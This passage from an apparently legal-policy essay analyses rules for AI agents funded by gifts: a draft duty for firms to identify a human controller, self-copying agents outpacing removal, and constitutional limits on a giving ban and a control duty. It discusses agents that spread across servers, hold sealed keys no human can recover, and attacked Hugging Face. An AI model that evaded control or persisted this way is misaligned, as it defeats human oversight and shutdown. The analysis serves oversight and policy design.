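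Proposers responded even less. The two largest, which accounted for about 40% of blocks, accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions throughout, while some others accepted none. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a follow-up by two of the researchers, looked at the ten largest proposers and found that each rarely changed its approach. Those that accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions weren't doing it for the money, since these blocks paid 15% to 23% less in fees. The researchers infer that these proposers value censorship resistance on principle, but some may have just accepted whatever block arrived or thought the sanctions didn't apply to them. The researchers couldn't tell which proposers and builders were American, so the study measured whether they cooperated, not whether they broke the law.

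Denton expects that even decentralised networks will develop a few key firms that regulators can use. The study supports this, since 12 builders made 79% of the blocks. But if each firm can process a payment alone, all of them have to refuse it to stop it. A stablecoin issuer can stop its own token by itself, and no other firm can process the payment in its place. A government that wants to be able to stop agents' payments would therefore gain more by working through a handful of issuers than through the whole of Ethereum.

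Tornado Cash differs from AI agents in other ways too. It becomes less useful to its remaining users each time someone leaves, whereas an endowed agent needs only one generous donor. A rule that stopped 72% of gifts might have little effect on the agent if it missed one from a millionaire. However, an agent usually needs a host, which can switch it off without anyone else's agreement, while the Tornado Cash contracts run on Ethereum itself and have no hosting fees.

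### A draft duty for firms

The intermediary duty could read as follows:

> If a bank, payment firm, crypto exchange, hosted-wallet company or cloud provider has good reason to think that an AI agent operates a customer's account, it must identify a human who can stop the agent and recover its assets, and check once a year that this person still can. If the firm can't find such a person, it must suspend the account after 30 days' notice and hold any money in it until a court decides who owns the money. A stablecoin issuer doesn't have to identify everyone who holds its tokens, but it must freeze an agent's tokens if a court finds that no human can recover them. The duty doesn't apply to accounts that handle less than $1,000 a year.

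For an ordinary business, this adds one line to a form. The firm whose software books flights would name a manager and confirm the name every January, and Truth Terminal's foundation could name someone on its staff.

The duty to check yearly would be most useful when an operator dies or loses interest, which at present might go unnoticed for years. The cloud provider would find out within about a year, by which time an agent that costs a dollar an hour would have spent at most around $9,000. If the operator had died leaving $50,000 in a hosted wallet, most of it would still be there for the heirs.

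The man in Columbus is a harder case. If the server is in his name, he can truthfully say that he can stop the agent by closing the account. But he can't recover the coins, and he might lie about that. The provider can't look inside the sealed processor to check, but the processor's attestation could help. If the code it identifies includes a function that returns the money to a named person on request, the provider can confirm this without seeing the key. Large providers could have their engineers check each popular agent program once, rather than once per customer. Unfamiliar code would be more expensive to check, and a small provider might reasonably turn the customer away.

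The main drawback of the duty is that firms will reject too many legitimate customers, because they face a fine for accepting the wrong customer but no penalty for turning away a legitimate one. Banks already close the accounts of charities and money-transfer shops for this reason. Some builders stopped processing Tornado Cash transactions after a ruling in a case to which they weren't parties. If every agent needs a compliance file, a cautious bank may refuse agents altogether, which would hurt businesses that use them openly more than people who use sealed keys. A legislature could reduce this problem by protecting firms that make a reasonable check and turn out to be wrong. It could also let customers appeal against a suspension before the 30 days are up.

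The duty would require firms to collect more information about people's finances, which raises privacy questions. It would not affect a gift of bitcoin to an agent running on a home computer, since no firm on the list holds an account for the bitcoin or the computer.

### Fewer agents or none

Qu and colleagues argue that cloud providers, platforms and governments can make autonomous agents less common but can't eliminate them, because an agent can spread across providers and countries and pay from its own wallet. They also doubt that the threat of liability would deter everyone, because releasing an agent is cheap and some people do it out of curiosity, ideology or malice.

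Autonomous AI agents will probably exist somewhere, because anyone with a few hundred dollars can try to set one up and no government controls every server in the world. But it may be possible to stop a particular agent, since most agents today depend on a host or account that one company can close.

A control that only slows self-copying agents down can still eliminate them if they were barely outpacing removal, because the paper's condition for survival is that new copies appear faster than people remove old ones. Suppose 100 copies are running, and each week the group adds 10% in new copies while people remove 8%. The group doubles in about eight months. If identity checks make servers harder to rent and halve the rate of new copies to 5%, the group instead shrinks by about 3% a week, and roughly one copy is left after three years. The same control would have little effect on a group that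 was copying itself ten times as fast.

A gift lets the agent rent more servers to copy itself onto and pay more for a host that checks its customers less. Firms that refuse suspicious transfers slow the copying, even if they never find the agent. But a giver can start a new agent after the last copy of the old one is gone, so the firms would have to keep checking transfers for as long as anyone wanted to start another.

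Qu and colleagues also warn that something rare can still be harmful, and give early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) as examples. How much it helps to have fewer agents depends on what each one can do. If each sends a few thousand phishing emails a day, cutting their number by 72% prevents about 72% of the emails. But if a single agent could carry out an attack as serious as the one on Hugging Face, a regulator would want to know how capable the remaining 28% were.

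## Free speech, association and religion as limits on a ban

Any of the three draft rules would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech and the free exercise of religion against Congress and the states. Courts have also read it to protect a right to associate with others to express shared views. No court has yet applied it to a gift to an AI agent, so both sides would argue from cases about campaign donations, a talking cat, draft cards and DVDs.

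### How closely a court looks

A judge first decides how good a reason the government needs. This choice often settles the case.

| Level of review | What triggers it | What the government must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational basis | The law doesn't burden speech, religion or another fundamental right | Some conceivable legitimate reason; it nearly always wins |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech, but for reasons unrelated to the message | An important interest, and a burden not much greater than necessary |
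| "Exacting" or "closely drawn" review | The law makes groups disclose their donors, or limits political contributions | An important interest and a close fit between the law and that interest |
| Strict scrutiny | The law depends on what people say, especially their viewpoint | A compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it; it usually loses |

For example, a ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. gets intermediate scrutiny, and a ban on loudspeakers that criticise the mayor gets strict scrutiny.

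Suppose a woman privately sends $50,000 to an agent with a sealed key because she wants it to keep running. She isn't communicating a message, so a court would probably apply rational basis review and uphold the ban on giving. For stricter review, she would need to show that her gift expresses something or pays for expression.

### Giving money as expression

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending because nearly every way of reaching a large audience costs money. But it upheld a $1,000 limit on contributions to a candidate. The Court reasoned that a contribution shows support but a larger one adds little to the message, and that when the candidate buys an advertisement with it, someone other than the donor is speaking.

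*NRSC v. FEC* (Kavanaugh, 2026) struck down limits on what parties spend in coordination with their candidates, but left the basic limits on contributions to candidates in place. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Invalidates Limits On Political Party Coordinated Expenditures*, a contribution limit must now be necessary, narrowly tailored and not disproportionate. The Court accepts such limits only to prevent the exchange of money for political favours.

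*Buckley* gives donors some protection, but its reasoning about contributions also helps the government, because the giving ban's $1,000 exception allows a symbolic gift and larger gifts stay lawful if a human can recover them. The government would have to persuade the court that the ban isn't a campaign-finance law, because such laws must aim to prevent the exchange of money for political favours, and keeping control of software is a different purpose. It would probably succeed, since the ban covers agents that trade or translate as well as agents that discuss elections.

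The First Amendment protects charities' requests for money. In *Village of Schaumburg v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois village's rule that barred charities from soliciting door to door unless they spent at least 75% of their receipts on charitable purposes. The Court reasoned that charities' requests for money are closely tied to what they say about their causes. An operator could therefore claim protection when he asks the public to support his agent. But the solicitation cases don't by themselves make the gift lawful, and if the gift is a crime, asking for it may not be protected either, because the First Amendment doesn't protect offers to make an illegal transaction.

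The closest decision may come from the Tornado Cash litigation. The users who sued the Treasury also argued that the sanctions kept them from donating privately to causes they supported. The Texas district court rejected this argument in 2023. It accepted that the First Amendment protects donations to some extent, but found no right to make them through a particular service. The appeals court later ruled for the users on other grounds. Under the district court's reasoning, a giver who can support an agent through a trust has no right to do it through a sealed wallet.

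### Publishing an agent's code

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that an encryption program's source code was speech, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new ruling. The federal appeals court that covers Ohio also held that the First Amendment protects source code, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), and that decision stands.

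Protection for code as speech doesn't extend to everything the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The appeals court in New York agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law regulated the program's ability to unlock DVDs rather than the information it gave readers. In 2024 the judge in Roman Storm's Tornado Cash case similarly rejected his argument that the charges should be dismissed because he had only written code.

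A state would therefore have trouble forbidding people to publish Automaton's code just because it describes an agent that funds itself. None of the draft rules forbids this. A giver who launches a smart contract that pays an agent $500 a month is both publishing a text and moving money, and the giving ban applies only to moving the money.

Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, worries that companies will claim free speech protection for everything their AI systems do, because the systems act entirely through code. Their argument would be too broad. Banks also move money by sending data, but that doesn't make bank fraud a form of speech.

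### The right to hear an agent

Courts have considered a speaker that isn't human. The owners of a cat named Blackie said he could talk, and collected contributions from passers-by in Augusta, Georgia. They sued when the city required a business licence. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1983 and remarked that Blackie was not a "person" and had no rights under the Bill of Rights.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway cited Blackie's case when she wrote that a chatbot isn't a person either. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this a straw man, because nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot. The company had its own rights. A person who gives to an agent also has rights, and keeps them even though the agent has none.

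People who want to hear an agent may also have a First Amendment claim. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver foreign "communist political propaganda". The Americans who wanted to read it had First Amendment rights, even though it was doubtful that the foreign governments that sent it did. In *The Listener's First Amendment*, Dobson Santiago (2026) applies this reasoning to chatbots and argues that a court should ask whether the output meant something to a reader rather than whether the machine counts as a speaker. The digital-rights group EFF also thinks that users have a right to receive what chatbots write. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) adds that companies make expressive choices when they select training data and set guardrails.

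Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' rights as listeners but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She relied on a separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform's owners still make an expressive choice if they tell a language model to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts qualify. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

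Goldman thinks that words strung together are obviously speech, and that the only sensible question for a court is who the speaker is. He is probably right that the words are speech, but the speaker is much harder to identify when an agent's operator has abandoned it than when a company runs a chatbot every day.

Later cases haven't resolved this. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to treat personalised social media feeds as the platforms' own speech. He compared them to a mirror of users' interests, according to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*. Another Florida court faces the question in lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that one victim's widow opposes OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

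Even if courts fully upheld listeners' rights, that might not help a giver much. A right to read what an agent writes doesn't obviously include a right to have someone else fund the agent irrevocably. Listeners' rights also have little to do with an agent that hires couriers or trades tokens. FIRE, a free-speech group, accepts in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that the First Amendment may apply differently to agents that take action in the world.

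### Laws aimed at conduct

In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). Under its test, the government may restrict conduct that also carries a message if

- the restriction is within the government's powers;
- it furthers an important interest;
- that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression;
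- it burdens expression no more than the interest requires.

Some laws don't have to pass even this test. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York tried to close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The Court held that the First Amendment didn't apply, because prostitution isn't expression and the state could have closed any other building for the same reason.

*Arcara* has an exception for laws that inevitably single out people engaged in expression. A giver could argue that a law about agents singles out writing, because agents built on language models do almost everything by writing. The government would answer that the giving ban depends on whether anyone can recover the assets, and that it applies the same way to a bot that only trades and an agent that writes poetry. The government has the better argument, but the law would look more neutral if it covered all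 software that holds assets nobody can recover.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) goes further in the government's favour. The plaintiffs wanted to teach a Kurdish group on the terrorist list how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The material-support law restricted this speech because of its content, so the Court applied a stricter test than in *O'Brien*. It still upheld the law by six votes to three. It reasoned that peaceful training can free a group's resources for violence and give the group legitimacy, and it deferred to the government on national security.

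The Court also noted that the law left people free to join a listed group and to argue for its cause independently, and it did not suggest that Congress could extend the ban to domestic organisations. The decision therefore gives only weak support to a rule about a domestic AI agent, such as one a hobbyist runs in Columbus.

An earlier ruling in the same litigation is more useful to the government because it was about money. In 2000 a federal appeals court in California reviewed the ban on donations to terrorist groups under the *O'Brien* test and upheld it, partly because donors can't control how a group uses their money. That reason applies even more strongly to an agent with a sealed key, because no human controls the money.

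### The giving ban against an artwork and a newsletter

An artist might livestream herself sending $50,000 to an agent with a sealed key, as a performance about giving up control. A retired teacher might send the same amount to another sealed-key agent that publishes a daily newsletter of political opinions.

A court would probably accept that the performance is expressive, because the artist means to convey a message and her viewers are likely to understand it. It would then apply the *O'Brien* test, since the ban would punish the same transfer even if it conveyed no message. She could argue that irrevocability is the whole point of the work, but O'Brien could have said the same about burning his draft card, and he lost. The artist can still perform the piece with $990 or speak freely about giving up control.

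The government's case is weakest on evidence. When a law burdens speech, the government must show that the harm is real, not conjectural. It can easily show that agents do damage, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no endowment, and the worst scenarios involving endowed agents are hypothetical. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court also struck down 35-foot buffer zones around abortion clinics because Massachusetts hadn't seriously tried less restrictive measures. The artist's lawyer would argue that the control duty is a less restrictive measure than a ban. The ban would probably still survive her challenge, though the government would have a stronger case after a serious incident involving an ownerless wallet.

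The teacher's gift pays for speech, which brings it closer to the spending that *Buckley* protects. She could also cite *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. But the giving ban doesn't single out publishers, and she could give the newsletter any amount through a foundation whose staff could recover the money.

She also has to decide whose opinions the agent is publishing. If they are hers, the agent is like a printing press, and she has a strong right to spend money on it. But then she can hardly say that she gave the agent the money for its own use. If the agent decides what to write, the opinions aren't hers, and she has funded a speaker that has no rights. The newsletter's readers don't have this problem, because under *Lamont* their claim doesn't depend on who wrote it. But no court has decided whether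 readers can challenge a rule about how other people fund what they read.

Courts would be much more likely to strike down the ban if it depended on what agents publish. Montana's law restricting campaign deepfakes covers anyone who pays for or sponsors one (Lutey, 2026, *Federal Judge Blocks Montana’s AI Campaign Ad Law*). In September 2026 a federal judge barred the state from enforcing the law against a political committee and its treasurer. She found that it treated equally deceptive material differently depending on whether it attacked or promoted a candidate, which made it "presumptively unconstitutional" (Idaho State Journal, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). A ban on funding agents that spread "misinformation" would probably fail for similar reasons.

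The judge protected only the plaintiffs, because the Supreme Court has told lower courts not to block laws for everyone. If the artist won a similar order, the teacher might have to bring her own lawsuit.

### The control duty and liability for words

The control duty burdens the artist less if she leaves someone able to stop the agent and recover the money. If she seals the last key as part of the show, she commits an offence under that duty too, and the *O'Brien* analysis is much the same.

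The draft has a defect, which the newsletter example shows. Suppose the newsletter falsely reports that a mayor took bribes. If nobody can stop the agent, the control duty makes the teacher liable for any harm it causes, even if she wasn't careless. But under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official can win damages for a false statement about his official conduct only if the defendant knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Private citizens have to prove less, but since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) states may not impose liability for defamation without fault. The control duty does this, so a court would very probably refuse to enforce it here.

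False information that isn't about a particular person raises a similar problem. FIRE cites the case of two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia and ate what they had picked. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because liability might make authors afraid to write about anything risky. That court would be unlikely to accept a rule that held someone liable only for donating to the book's author.

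The legislature could fix this by leaving harm from published statements to the ordinary law of defamation and negligence. The exception mustn't cover all harm caused by words, because that would include phishing emails. The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud, so the stricter liability could still apply to it. With this change, the control duty would be easier to defend than the giving ban, because people could still support a publishing agent generously as long as someone could stop the agent.

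### The intermediary duty and anonymous association

The intermediary duty would barely affect the artist, since it imposes nothing on givers. A firm's decision to suspend an agent's account would depend on something other than expression, as the order in *Arcara* did.

Suspending the newsletter's server account would silence it, but its operator could prevent the suspension by naming a person who had the required control. He might object that this would end his anonymity. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Ohio couldn't fine a woman for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The intermediary duty is milder than Ohio's law, because the operator gives his name to a firm and the newsletter can remain unsigned.

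People who fund an agent together could also invoke their right of association. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the Court refused to let Alabama obtain a civil rights group's membership list, because members could face reprisals. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) it struck down California's demand for the names of charities' major donors. The state had collected these names from thousands of charities but seldom used them in investigations. A rule that made firms report everyone who gave money to an agent would be open to the same challenge. The draft requires only the name of one person in control, so an agent's admirers could still meet, argue for it and keep their names private.

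Recent rulings on age checks may help the government. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify visitors' ages. In June 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media, a decision Masnick criticises (Masnick and Gellis, *netchoice*). These cases show that requiring an identity check before someone can reach lawful speech isn't automatically unconstitutional. But both cases concern children, and *Paxton* rested on the state's power to keep minors from sexual material they have no right to see.

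Officials could also misuse the duty. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA proceed with its claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers and banks to stop doing business with it because of its views on guns. If a regulator told cloud companies to check only agents that criticised the governor, the newsletter's operator could bring the same kind of claim. Written, random audits would reduce this risk.

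The intermediary duty is the safest of the three rules under the First Amendment. It doesn't punish anyone for giving or publishing, and an operator can keep his agent online by naming one person. The giving ban is the most vulnerable because it forbids the gift itself and a challenger can point to the other two rules as less restrictive ways to control agents.

### Gifts to AI-centred religions

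People can give to a religion that venerates AI without giving to an AI agent. Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving car engineer, founded a church called Way of the Future to promote a deity based on AI. When he closed it, about $175,000 of its money went to a civil rights fund. Humans controlled the money throughout, so none of the draft rules would have stopped people from donating to the church. The rules would apply if a congregation sent its collection to a sealed wallet.

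The congregation's main obstacle would be *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990). Oregon had denied unemployment benefits to two men who lost their jobs after taking peyote, an illegal drug, at a Native American religious ceremony. The Supreme Court held that a neutral law that applies to everyone needs no special justification when it happens to burden religion. Courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that targets a religion, and legislators could expose the ban to that test by citing "AI cults" as a reason for it.

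Even without such remarks, the ban's exceptions could expose it to a free exercise challenge. In *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), a case about prayer meetings in private homes during the pandemic, the Court said that a law isn't generally applicable if it treats any comparable secular activity better than religious activity. Activities are comparable if they pose similar risks to the interest behind the law. Under the giving ban, a customer may pay $50,000 for translations from a sealed-key agent, but a believer may not give the same agent $50,000. Either way, the agent ends up with the money and nobody can take it back, so the believer would have a good argument for strict scrutiny. The $1,000 exception is less of a problem because believers can use it too.

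Believers could also challenge a federal ban under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which requires strict scrutiny whenever the federal government substantially burdens someone's religious exercise, even through a neutral law. The act hasn't applied to state laws since 1997, but many states have passed their own versions, and Ohio's supreme court has interpreted the state constitution to impose a similar rule. A believer in Dayton could therefore demand strict scrutiny of a state ban as well as a federal one.

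She would first have to show that her belief is sincere. Courts may examine this, but under *United States v. Ballard* (1944), a fraud case about a religious movement that solicited donations, they may not decide whether the belief is true. A follower of Truth Terminal's joke religion would probably fail. In 2016 a federal judge in Nebraska rejected a prisoner's claim to practise the religion of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, which the judge regarded as satire. A court would find it much harder to dismiss a claim from somebody who prays to an agent every day and gives it a tenth of her income.

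A federal appeals court ruled in the 1990s that the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 protected a Minnesota couple's donations to their church. The couple had given $13,450 in the year before they went bankrupt, and the trustee who collected money for their creditors tried to get it back. The case shows that donating can be religious exercise, but the church was an ordinary one with human leaders, and no court has decided whether giving money to a machine can also qualify.

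The government would then need a compelling reason to refuse this believer an exemption. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), the Supreme Court let a small church use a hallucinogenic tea because general statements about dangerous drugs weren't enough and the government already allowed Native Americans to use peyote. General statements about dangerous AI probably wouldn't be enough either, and the exception for customers would again look like evidence that the government can tolerate some sealed-key agents with money. The government would have a stronger case if it showed what this agent can do and that nobody could stop it if it began to cause harm.

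The control duty would be easier to defend, because the congregation could give as much as it liked. Some believers might still think it sacrilege for a human to control the agent's money. A court could ask whether the government needs both parts of the duty. If the agent runs on one server and can't move, the court might let the congregation give up the key to the wallet as long as someone can still switch off the machine.

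## Property rights, vagueness and the division of powers

A giver who loses on free speech and religion can still argue that the money is hers to give to anyone or anything she likes. The US Constitution doesn't mention a right to give property away. Its Due Process Clauses forbid governments from arbitrarily depriving people of property, but courts give economic regulations only rational basis review, which the giving ban would almost certainly pass. She has a stronger argument under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. A law that lets an owner keep her property can still count as a taking if it restricts too much of what she can do with it.

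### Eagle feathers and fractions of land

In the 1970s, regulations forbade dealers in Native American artifacts from selling objects decorated with eagle feathers, even objects older than the federal laws protecting the birds. Justice William Brennan's opinion in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) found no taking. It described ownership as a "bundle" of rights and held that an owner who loses one "strand" but keeps the rest has no claim to compensation. Brennan called it "crucial" that the dealers could still keep the objects, transport them, give them away or leave them by will.

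Brennan was explaining why the dealers had kept enough of their rights. He didn't say that an owner must keep each one, though a giver could read this as guaranteeing her right to make gifts.

Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court set a limit in *Hodel v. Irving* (1987). The government had allotted land to individual members of Native American tribes, and over generations it was divided among so many heirs that one 40-acre tract had 439 owners. The owner with the smallest share was due one cent every 177 years. In 1983 Congress provided that when an owner died, any share that was 2% or less of a tract and had earned under $100 in the past year would go to the tribe without payment. The Court struck this down. It accepted that the problem was serious and that few owners had invested in the land expecting to pass it on. But it held that abolishing both wills and inheritance for a kind of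 property went too far, even though owners could still give their shares away while they were alive.

Congress had meanwhile amended the law so that an owner could leave a small share to someone who already owned part of the same tract. In *Babbitt v. Youpee* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court found that this wasn't enough either, because the amended law was "shrinking drastically the universe of possible successors", who would seldom include the owner's own descendants.

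Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Irving* that the ruling effectively limited *Allard*, the feather case, to its facts, while Brennan saw nothing in it that did. A government defending the giving ban would prefer Brennan's view but could probably win under Scalia's too, because the ban excludes only one class of recipient, which can't take title anyway. The land law in *Irving* excluded almost everyone an owner might want to choose. Under the ban, the woman in Dayton could still sell her bitcoin, give it to any person or charity, or leave it to her niece. She could also put it under an agent's control if somebody could get it back.

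She might reply that the law lets her destroy her bitcoin by sending it to an address with no key, so it should also let her put it beyond reach by giving it to an autonomous agent. But unlike destroyed coins, coins given to an agent can still be used to pay for a server or hire a courier.

### Seizing the wallet

The giving ban punishes the giver but does not take the coins. A legislature might also want to confiscate them, but whether the government would then owe compensation is a harder question. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court held that the government must normally pay when it takes personal property outright.

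Governments don't have to pay for property they confiscate because of a crime. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Court let Michigan take a couple's car after the husband had sex with a prostitute in it, and the wife, who knew nothing about it, received no compensation for her half. Federal law now generally protects innocent owners, and the Eighth Amendment limits how much the government can take. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 from a man whose only crime was failing to declare it at an airport. A giver could cite that case if her $50,000 came from lawful savings. The government would answer that failing to declare the cash did little harm, while her gift put money under a sealed-key agent's control, which the ban is meant to prevent.

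The state may owe compensation to an owner who committed no crime. The owner would be the giver if her gift failed, or the operator if a court treated the gift as made to him.

The payment might be very small. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), the Court held that compensation depends on what the owner lost, not on what the government gained. The case concerned interest on clients' money that lawyers held too briefly for any client to have earned anything from it, so the government owed the clients nothing. A giver who sealed the only key had already lost any practical use of her coins, so if a stablecoin issuer later froze them and reissued them to the state, a court could well decide that she had lost almost nothing. She would have a better claim if she had been about to recover the coins herself, for example by persuading the issuer to return them.

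If the Ohio bill's attribution clause awarded the Dayton woman's bitcoin to the man in Columbus, the legislature would have taken one person's property and given it to another without paying her. It couldn't easily avoid this problem by declaring that the bitcoin was never hers. The Supreme Court ruled in *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023) that a state can't avoid the Takings Clause by redefining property so that the owner no longer has any. In that case, a Minnesota county had sold an elderly woman's flat for $40,000 to collect a $15,000 tax debt and kept the difference.

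A legislature could more safely require owners to claim their property. In *Texaco v. Short* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld an Indiana law under which mineral rights lapsed after twenty years without use unless the owner filed a short form. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *Babbitt v. Youpee* (1997), wanted to uphold the law about small shares of land on similar reasoning, because states may attach conditions to keeping property. A law for AI agents could give anyone with a claim to an agent's wallet two years to come forward and name a person to take control of it. After that, the state could keep any coins it managed to obtain.

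Due process would still require an attempt to notify the owner, who may be anonymous. Courts have long accepted newspaper notices for owners nobody can identify. In 2022 a New York court let a crypto exchange notify hackers by sending the wallet that held the stolen coins a token with a link to the notice. If the wallet belongs to an AI agent, such a message might reach the software but no person.

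### What "autonomous" would have to mean

Due process also requires a criminal law to be clear enough for ordinary people to understand what it forbids. People can break a vague law while trying to obey it, and the police can decide whom to arrest under it. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people stopped by the police to show "credible and reliable" identification, because each officer could decide what that meant.

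A ban on funding "autonomous" agents would face the same objection, because almost every agent does some things, but not everything, without asking. The two draft rules avoid the word, but they don't define "AI agent", and any definition has to distinguish an ordinary tool from an agent that nobody controls.

Suppose a retired chemist in Toledo runs an agent that collects and publishes old recipes however it likes. She has put $50,000 in stablecoins into a smart contract that lets the agent spend up to $500 a day on its own. Larger payments need her signature. She can close the agent's server account, but if the server stops responding for two days, a backup starts on another machine, which the agent rented and she has no password for. If she asks for her money back, the contract returns whatever is left 60 days later.

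**No human approval.** If an agent is autonomous when it acts without human approval, a prosecutor could point to the $500 payments, which nobody approves one by one. The chemist could answer that she approved them all when she set the limit. Both readings are reasonable, which is a problem in a criminal law. The legislature could specify that approval means approving each payment, but then most agents with shopping budgets would count as autonomous, since people set these budgets to avoid approving each one.

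**No human able to stop it.** This test is hard to apply, though it sounds more concrete. The chemist doesn't know whether she could stop the agent. She might persuade the second host to close its account, but there might be a third machine. A skilled engineer might manage what she can't. If the definition counts anyone who could stop the agent, including a host acting on a court order, it covers almost no agent on a rented server. A giver would also have to predict, before paying, whether anybody could shut down software that might already have moved.

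**No human able to recover the assets.** The contract settles this question, because it makes the chemist wait 60 days to recover her money and the giving ban allows only 30. She has therefore broken the ban, even though the agent can spend at most $30,000 during the wait and she will get back at least $20,000. This may seem harsh, since she arranged to get much of her money back, but she could have known before she sent it that she would break the ban, and she could have complied by shortening the wait to 30 days.

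The recovery test does not depend on how clever or independent an agent is. It would cover a simple program with a sealed key but not a brilliant one that pays with a cancellable card. That is an advantage in a law about giving money, because a jury can read a contract more easily than it can assess a machine's independence. The legislature would still have to separate agents from ordinary smart contracts, such as one that locks up a child's savings until her eighteenth birthday. It could limit the ban to software that uses a trained model to choose whom to pay or how much, which the savings contract does not do.

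The control duty does need a test for what counts as stopping an agent, because an operator must be able to stop it. Courts tolerate more vagueness in laws that impose damages than in laws that impose prison terms, so the duty's liability clause would probably survive a vagueness challenge. Its criminal clause would be clearer if it covered only someone who knowingly gives up the last working login to a machine running the agent.

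### "A fair price"

The vaguest words in the giving ban are in its exception for customers who pay "a fair price". During and after the First World War, Congress made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities, and prosecutors charged a St. Louis grocer over the price of sugar. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Supreme Court struck down this part of the law because it set no standard that anyone could follow. A collector would find it even harder to know the fair price of a poem by an AI agent than a grocer would to know the fair price of sugar.

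A requirement of intent could keep the exception from being unconstitutionally vague. In *United States v. National Dairy Products* (1963), the Court allowed prosecutions for selling at "unreasonably low prices" because the law also required intent to destroy competition. The giving ban could similarly punish a customer only if she knew the price was far too high and overpaid to fund an agent whose assets nobody could recover. This would protect people who pay a lot for a poem because they like it, but it would make disguised gifts harder to prosecute.

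### Who may legislate

Congress can pass only laws that the Constitution authorises, and here it would rely on its power over interstate and foreign commerce. The House text of *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill on oversight of the most advanced AI systems, expressly refers to that power in its title. Crypto transfers cross state lines, so Congress could probably regulate even a gift from one Ohioan to another's agent. A hobbyist who gives an agent processor time on her home computer is a harder case, but in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) the Supreme Court let Congress penalise a farmer for growing extra wheat to use on his own farm, because many such farmers together affected the market.

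States need no special authorisation. They already write most of the law on property, trusts, wills and companies, and most criminal law. Congress can't order states to use that power on its behalf. For example, it could bar companies without a human in control from interstate commerce, but it couldn't make Ohio's filing office reject their forms.

A state's main difficulty is regulating conduct outside its borders. Ohio can punish someone in Dayton for sending coins to an agent in Virginia, since the sender acts in Ohio. It can probably also punish a Californian who knowingly funds an agent that does harm in Ohio. But it has no good claim over a Californian who funds an agent in Nevada, and when an agent moves between servers, it can be hard to tell which case applies.

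*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes it much harder for firms to challenge one state's intermediary duty on the ground that it would force them to change their business everywhere. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' claim that the law was invalid because it changed how farmers elsewhere worked. Ohio could therefore require an exchange to check agents' accounts as a condition of serving Ohio customers. But it couldn't favour Ohio exchanges, and most of the justices left room to challenge a law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

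### Companies from other states

If Delaware creates its company run by an AI agent, or another state tolerates a company with no members, Ohio may not want to recognize it. The Constitution requires states to give "full faith and credit" to one another's laws and court judgments. Courts apply this strictly to judgments, so a victim who wins damages in Ohio can collect them from an operator in California. They apply it much more loosely to statutes. Ohio could refuse to let such a company open a local office, and Ohio's ordinary fraud and negligence laws would apply to whatever the company did there.

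A state couldn't treat a company formed in another state as nonexistent. In *Allenberg Cotton Co. v. Pittman* (1974), Mississippi's courts had refused to enforce a Tennessee merchant's contract because the merchant hadn't registered in Mississippi. The Supreme Court reversed because the contract was part of interstate commerce. The Ohio bill voids the appointment of an AI system as a company officer and doesn't limit this to Ohio companies. A court would probably not enforce that clause against a Delaware company that trades online with customers in Ohio.

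### Federal efforts to displace state AI laws

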